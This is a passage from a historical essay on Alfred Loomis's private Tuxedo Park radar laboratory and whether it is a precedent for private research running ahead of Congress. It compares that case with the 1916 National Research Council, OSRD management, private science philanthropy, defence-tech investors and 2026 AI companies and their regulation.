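After the war, Ernest Lawrence said that, without Loomis, radar development "would have been retarded greatly, at an enormous cost in American lives". *Fortune* published this judgement in 1946, and Alvarez later quoted it in his memoir. Both men were close friends of Loomis, and Lawrence had served on his committee, so neither was an independent witness.

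In support of his conclusion, Lawrence praised Loomis for leading the committee boldly, helping to settle patent disputes that were holding up radar, and using his wealth to entertain the right people. Loomis did all of this except the entertaining as a public official. In the passage that Alvarez quotes, Lawrence doesn't mention the Doppler radar or anything else from the Tuxedo Park laboratory.

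The United States would very likely have had the magnetron without Loomis, and it had companies that could use it. Bell's engineers designed most of the Navy's gun-control radars during the war, and they switched to microwaves as soon as they could.

Other companies had experience with microwave detection too. General Electric published an account of detecting objects by the Doppler effect in 1936, four years before Loomis's team did it on the golf course. Before the war, RCA had some success with pulsed radar at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which was closer than Loomis's set to what the Radiation Laboratory later built. These companies could have resumed that work once they had the magnetron.

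The Allies would have had microwave radar even without the Radiation Laboratory. In June 1941 a member of its staff took a night-fighter set to England to compare with a British one. The American set had a stronger transmitter and the British set had a more sensitive receiver, so they performed about equally well overall. Canada was developing a microwave radar for anti-aircraft guns at the same time. But neither Britain nor Canada could match the number of scientists and factories that the Americans could put to work.

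The work of the Army and Navy laboratories is a weaker argument against Lawrence. Their longer-wave sets were the only radars American forces had at the time of Pearl Harbor, and many remained useful until 1945. But both services had left microwave research largely to civilians, and Bush and Compton would have needed someone else to organise it if Loomis had not been available.

Another chairman might have been slower or less confident. The National Defense Research Committee recalled that not everyone believed microwave radar could be ready in time for the war. Loomis's own committee was gloomy when it met on 7 February 1941, because the laboratory's radar had still not detected an aircraft. During the meeting, the laboratory's staff telephoned to say it had just detected one, and the committee passed a vote of confidence in the project. There is no record of what Loomis would have done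 without the call.

### How much time did the private laboratory save?

The Radiation Laboratory's staff held their first general meeting on 11 November 1940 and had a radar working less than eight weeks later. The people from Tuxedo Park may have helped their colleagues learn faster, but they could not have saved much time. Even if the work had taken twice as long without them, the first radar would have been ready at the end of February instead of the beginning of January.

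Canada, which had no such laboratory, copied the magnetron about two months after Bell did, though its smaller industry probably explains part of that delay. Both comparisons suggest that the private start saved weeks or a few months, but neither gives an exact figure.

Saving two months in the laboratory did not always bring a weapon into use two months earlier. The first night-fighter sets were ready before their aircraft, and the first production SCR-584 arrived seventeen months after the Army successfully tested the prototype. Time mattered more against submarines. The ten B-18s began flying with radar in the spring of 1942, when U-boats were attacking ships along the American coast, and a delay of two months might have led to the loss of more ships and lives.

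The private laboratory also contributed indirectly by helping to make Loomis a government official. Without his microwave experiments, he might not have been in a position to propose Loran to the committee or order the landing sets, although his friendship with Bush and Compton might have got him the job anyway. The other founding members, Bowles, Bown and Willis, also knew the field and could have led the committee.

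Nobody can reliably estimate how many months Loomis saved as chairman, because nobody knows how well one of these men would have done in his place. Loran is the one case where his absence might have left a lasting gap. Britain's Gee could guide bombers only about as far as the Ruhr, so it could not have replaced Loran over the mid-Atlantic or most of the Pacific.

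## Is Tuxedo Park a precedent for private research that runs ahead of a legislature?

Tuxedo Park is a precedent for starting military research with private money before a legislature has considered it. It is much weaker evidence that private research can determine what a country later builds. Federal officials made most of the important choices about American microwave radar in 1940, with money that Congress had let the President spend at his discretion.

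### The argument

The case for calling it a precedent has three steps:

1. A private owner needs no appropriation, so he can begin military research before a legislature has discussed it.
2. Early work can fix what the state later adopts, because it produces the first equipment, trained people and laboratories.
3. A private owner can therefore make strategically decisive choices before anyone votes on them.

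No law required Loomis to get permission before spending money on radar research, which he began in the spring of 1939. The case for treating Tuxedo Park as a precedent therefore depends on whether his early work determined what the government adopted. His early start alone does not show this, because the government might have made the same choices without him.

The best evidence for the argument is who ran the government's microwave programme and where. When Congress first voted money for the OSRD, in the second half of 1941, Loomis had been running the programme for about a year and its laboratory was at MIT. His private spending had contributed to both choices by helping to qualify him for the post and strengthening MIT's microwave group. The NDRC had also chosen microwaves partly because civilian laboratories already had some experience with them. By 1941, reversing these choices would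 have meant breaking up a working laboratory as war approached.

Small sums can have this kind of influence. So few Americans worked on microwaves in 1939 that a donor who supported a handful of them supported a good part of the field, and the government would soon need those people.

### Objections

The Radiation Laboratory scrapped Loomis's radar and built pulsed sets around the British magnetron instead, which is the most obvious objection to treating Tuxedo Park as a precedent. A defender can reply that the Tuxedo Park staff took their skills to MIT, but those skills were adaptable. The staff could work on pulsed radar as soon as they had a magnetron, so their earlier work gave the government an option without committing it to anything.

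Public money also soon far exceeded private money. If Loomis spent about $120,000 on radar, which is only a rough guess, the Radiation Laboratory's contracts came to almost 900 times as much. His money does not seem to have set the direction of the work, which can make a small early payment matter more than a large later one. The Army and Navy had tried microwaves before he did, and the British chose a wavelength of 10 centimetres without him. His laboratory probably saved weeks or a few months in a choice that others were already making. That can be valuable in a war, but it is not decisive in the sense the argument requires.

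Finally, Congress had voted the President's emergency fund before the NDRC approved the Radiation Laboratory. However, Loomis had started more than a year before that vote, and Congress did not know it was paying for microwave radar. Until June 1940 Loomis was ahead of Congress, and little that he did bound anyone else. For the next year or so, federal officials with federal money were ahead of Congress. Loomis was one of them, but the NDRC had given him that power.

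Bush's admission that the NDRC was an "end run" concerns this second period. Jain's *The Tower of Science*, an August 2025 essay for the Good Science Project's newsletter, also quotes Bush's next sentence, where he called this the only way to launch a broad programme "rapidly and on an adequate scale". Bush was defending his use of the President's authority and money. The events of 1940 are therefore a better precedent for a President spending discretionary funds than for a wealthy person running a private laboratory.

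### The National Research Council of 1916

Private gifts had helped start American war research once before. In April 1916, after a German attack on the passenger ship *Sussex*, President Woodrow Wilson called on the National Academy of Sciences to bring government, university and industrial laboratories together for national defence. The Academy, a private body that Congress had chartered in 1863 to advise the government, responded by creating the National Research Council under the astronomer George Ellery Hale.

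Hale (1918) recalled in *War Activities of the National Research Council* that the new council was "essentially without funds". The Academy's charter helps to explain why. In it, Congress required the Academy to investigate any scientific subject for any department that asked, but provided no regular budget, so expenses had to come from whatever appropriations Congress might make.

The Engineering Foundation filled the gap. The national engineering societies had set it up to promote research, with an endowment from the manufacturer Ambrose Swasey. The foundation put all its resources at the council's disposal, lent the council its secretary and provided an office in New York. Swasey and another donor, Edward Adams, gave extra money. Hale did not say how much any of this was worth. He was speaking at an event the foundation had sponsored, so he had reason to praise it generously.

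The government then took up the research council's work in stages. In February 1917 the Council of National Defense, the Cabinet group that Roosevelt revived in 1940 to create the NDRC, asked for the research council's cooperation and soon made it the group's department of science and research. In July the Army's chief signal officer asked the research council to organise a Signal Corps science division, which the physicist Robert Millikan ran. By May 1918 the research council had ample funds from other sources, and Wilson issued an executive order asking the Academy to make it permanent.

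In one respect this case fits the argument better than Tuxedo Park does, because the government kept the organisation that private donors had supported. But the donors did not choose the policy. President Wilson had asked for the council before they funded it, and he approved the plan for it in a letter that July. The donors supported it until other money arrived, much as MIT and Rockefeller promised to do for the Radiation Laboratory in 1941.

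Loomis's work in 1939 was more independent, since no government department seems to have asked for it, but this also made it easier to ignore. The National Research Council had the President's backing from the start, whereas Loomis's radar had no official user until he joined the government himself.

### What made wartime research work?

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat have studied how the OSRD operated and whether it is a useful model for later crises. Their paper *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022) identifies six elements: designing the organisation, setting priorities, selecting researchers, giving them incentives, coordinating their work and getting the results into use. Private financing is not among them. Loomis's laboratory appears in a footnote about early radar experiments, alongside those of the Army and Navy.

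Setting priorities was quick because few people had to agree. Civilian specialists worked out proposals with the military, the NDRC voted on them weekly, and Bush made the final decision. Urgent requests could go straight to him. His first condition for any project was that it help win the war, so most of the money went to applied research that might produce results in time.

The NDRC surveyed the staff and facilities of American universities in the summer of 1940 to find researchers. It preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and buildings, although its leaders expected criticism for giving so much to a few institutions. Ten universities received 61.5 per cent of the OSRD's research spending. By October 1941, before the United States was at war, the work had involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists.

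The contracts were unusually loose. They described a problem in general terms and left the method to the scientists. They were short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that the NDRC would extend them if the work went well. The money was public, and Gross and Sampat call the agency's effectively unrestricted budget "a boon" to it.

Private money also mattered in a less direct way, because companies' earlier research had given them skills the government needed and, with them, bargaining power. Several companies refused to sign the NDRC's first contracts, which let the government decide who would own any inventions. They argued that they had spent years of effort and large sums of their own money developing their know-how. The NDRC gave way and let companies patent what they invented, in return for a free licence for military use. The government kept the right to the patents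 at laboratories it had largely created and equipped, including the Radiation Laboratory.

Penicillin is the best example of private financing within the wartime programme. Drug companies paid for their own work on producing natural penicillin, partly from patriotism and partly to keep up with competitors. The OSRD's medical committee passed information between the companies, obtained waivers from antitrust rules and organised clinical tests. Other agencies helped the companies get equipment and build plants. Monthly output rose from 40 million units in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At roughly a million units per patient, that was enough to treat 40 patients a month in 1942 and nearly 650,000 in June 1945.

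Public officials had persuaded these companies to take part, and the armed forces wanted the drug, so the companies were not running ahead of the state. Commercial risk may also have slowed them. The OSRD was supporting a rival attempt to synthesize penicillin, and some companies allegedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic version could have made worthless.

The government also benefited from donated time. Gross and Sampat (2020) report in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of their study, that the leaders of the OSRD's divisions were typically volunteers. Loomis could afford to work without pay.

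They rely partly on histories by Bush and his colleagues, who wanted to influence science policy after the war, and they advise readers to treat these histories with caution. The OSRD also did everything on their list at once, so no one can tell from its record how much each element contributed. Still, nothing they write suggests that the agency succeeded because private patrons had started the work.

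### Praise for private patrons

Loomis's admirers have used his story for different purposes. When Conant's book came out, Physics Today treated Loomis's life as a lesson in how to organise science in a national emergency. The Wilson Quarterly joked that Bill Gates was wasting his fortune by comparison, though Gates had given $12 million in 1992 for a new department of molecular biotechnology at the University of Washington, a gift that advocates of private science funding now celebrate.

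One such advocate is the Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors. Its *Loomis Laboratory* credits Loomis with using business skills and "timely personal donations" to keep military bureaucracy from delaying radar. It also says that he had a working prototype by early 1941 and took charge of the national effort when the United States entered the war.

The entry's dates are misleading. The radar that began working in early 1941 belonged to the Radiation Laboratory, and Loomis had chaired the Microwave Committee since July 1940, well before Pearl Harbor. There is also little evidence of personal donations to the laboratory. Most of the speed that the entry attributes to a private patron therefore came from a federal programme.

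Karl Zinsmeister makes a stronger general case for private money in *The Power of Science Philanthropy* (Philanthropy Roundtable, 2016), which does not mention Loomis. He argues that public agencies are slow and prefer safe projects. The physicists Eric Betzig and Harald Hess, for example, could not face applying for a government grant, so they put up about $25,000 each and built a new kind of microscope in Hess's living room within a couple of months. Betzig later shared a Nobel Prize for this work.

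The biologist Leroy Hood applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, for money to build an automatic DNA sequencer. He recalled that his proposal got some of the worst scores the agency had ever given. The retail magnate Sol Price then gave him $200,000 a year, and the machine was running by 1986.

These examples show that a private donor can rescue a good idea that public reviewers would reject. They don't show how often donors are right, because Zinsmeister was writing for donors and chose successes. He also cites a 2009 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which is better evidence because it had a comparison group. It found that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. But the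 study emphasised the institute's patience and tolerance of early failure, both of which a public agency could in principle offer.

A microscope in a living room does not commit a country to anything either. Donors to ordinary science can move quickly without raising any question of public consent. Zinsmeister's examples therefore support the claim that private money can be fast, but they are little help in deciding whether private patrons should start military programmes.

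Jain draws a different lesson from Loomis, that research money goes to better projects when scientists help to allocate it, and that the government should recruit more people who understand both science and policy. She would expand programmes such as the National Science Foundation's rotator programme, which brings academics into the agency for temporary posts. She admires Loomis's speed. Within two days of meeting the British, he had arranged for Bell to make thirty magnetrons.

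Her history is sometimes imprecise. She says the Microwave Committee was created after the magnetron arrived, but by then it had been meeting for two months, so her account leaves out some of the government's preparation. Her proposal still fits the evidence better than the Philanthropy Roundtable's, because Loomis achieved the most as an official with public money to spend.

Jain sees little danger in giving someone like Loomis freedom. In arguing for loose supervision, she repeats Bush's remark that Loomis obeyed nobody before he joined the wartime agency.

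### The danger of a well-connected few

Bush's remark could just as easily be read as a warning. Loomis owed much of his influence to his friends, his trusteeships and his cousin. Shapin writes that during the war people described him as Stimson's unofficial "minister without portfolio". No one had elected him, and most voters had no idea what he was doing. The NDRC also recruited its first scientists largely through its members' personal networks. This worked well because the members knew many good physicists, but it gave outsiders no way to question their choices.

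Bush acknowledged that critics of the NDRC complained about the "end run" at the time, but no recent writer seems to have used Loomis as the main example of how a few private people can commit a nation without its consent. The closest historical parallel is a 1945 dispute involving several of the same men.

The OSRD was due to close at the end of the war, and the armed services wanted civilian scientists to go on developing weapons afterward. In November 1944 Stimson and the Secretary of the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a Research Board for National Security. Frank Jewett, still the Academy's president, supported the plan, and Karl Compton became chairman of the board's executive committee. The Army and Navy would supply the money, but the Academy, a private corporation, would appoint the members.

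*The Postwar Organization of Science*, from the National Academy of Sciences, describes how the plan failed. In March 1945 Harold Smith, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, warned Roosevelt that the board "would not be responsible to any part of the Government". Smith thought an agency answerable to the President should direct weapons research. Roosevelt agreed and barred the Army and Navy from transferring any money to the Academy for the board.

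Jewett argued before a House committee that a new federal agency would be "devilishly hard to modify or eliminate" if it turned out badly, whereas the Academy could easily change a board of its own. But the Academy would have decided when to change it, so this flexibility did not address Smith's objection about who could overrule the scientists.

Bush did not want the Academy's board to become permanent either. By May 1945 he was telling Congress that it should fund a government research organisation directly, so he was not recommending his end run of 1940 for peacetime. He also wrote little about philanthropy in his report of that year, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, although he ran the Carnegie Institution. *The Endless Frontier* (National Academies, 2020) partly attributes this to Bush's experience that only the federal government could now pay for research on the scale the war had shown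 was necessary.

Private investors have since returned to weapons development on a large scale. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investment in defence technology companies had grown to nine times its 2020 level. Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, told the paper that his department had asked investment firms to enter the field and almost all had refused at first.

These firms want the government to change how it buys weapons, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) critically calls them a growing chorus. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, published a 7,000-word call for reforms to "reboot the arsenal of democracy", borrowing a phrase Roosevelt made famous in 1940. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is putting more than $1 billion into defence technology, wants less regulation.

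The argument about early work is stronger for a company that has already built a weapon than it was for Loomis. Such a company can offer the weapon for immediate delivery and lobby for rules that make it easier to buy. Its investors also lose money if the government chooses something else. Congress still has to fund the purchase, but it may be choosing among products that private investors selected years before.

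### The comparison with AI companies

No published work appears to cite Loomis as a precedent for AI companies. The cases have something in common, since private companies have developed a technology of military importance while Congress is still debating how to govern it. They also differ in ways that affect the argument.

AI companies spend far more than Loomis did. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Gross and Sampat put the OSRD's total spending at a little over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Anthropic's figure is nearly a hundred times larger, though it covers future commitments rather than actual spending. The government outspent Loomis within months of opening the Radiation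 Laboratory, but it would need an enormous appropriation to outspend the AI companies.

The companies also have a commercial motive. Loomis did not sell his radar, and he closed his laboratory when the government opened a better one. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same report. A company with that much revenue can keep operating whether or not the state adopts its work, and its investors have a reason to resist any order to stop. Its decisions can therefore have large effects before any government becomes a customer.

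On the other hand, AI development is much more public than Loomis's work was. Loomis tested his radar from a disguised van, while AI companies advertise their products. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also reported in his newsletter in 2026 that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the United States to help them pace the technology's progress. Legislators who do nothing about AI are therefore choosing not to act, whereas Congress in 1939 could not have debated Loomis's radar because it had never heard of the project.

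The government took over Loomis's project by moving his staff into a laboratory it paid for. Some people have expected something similar for AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "IV. The Project", an essay in *Situational Awareness*, that by about 2026 or 2027 Washington would be asking whether it needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

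So far the government has tried to control the companies' models without taking over their laboratories. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licences. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

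This resembles the government's actions in 1940 more than it resembles anything Loomis did with his own money. In both cases officials used broad powers that Congress had already granted, without waiting for a law about the new technology. Roosevelt's officials used theirs to start research, while the Commerce Department used its powers to hold back the products of research that private companies had done.

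Congress does have AI bills before it, and the companies are trying to influence them. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

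In 1940 Bush could start without a new law because the President gave him money and authority. AI companies already have the money and can keep developing models while Congress considers the bills, unless officials find an existing power to stop them.
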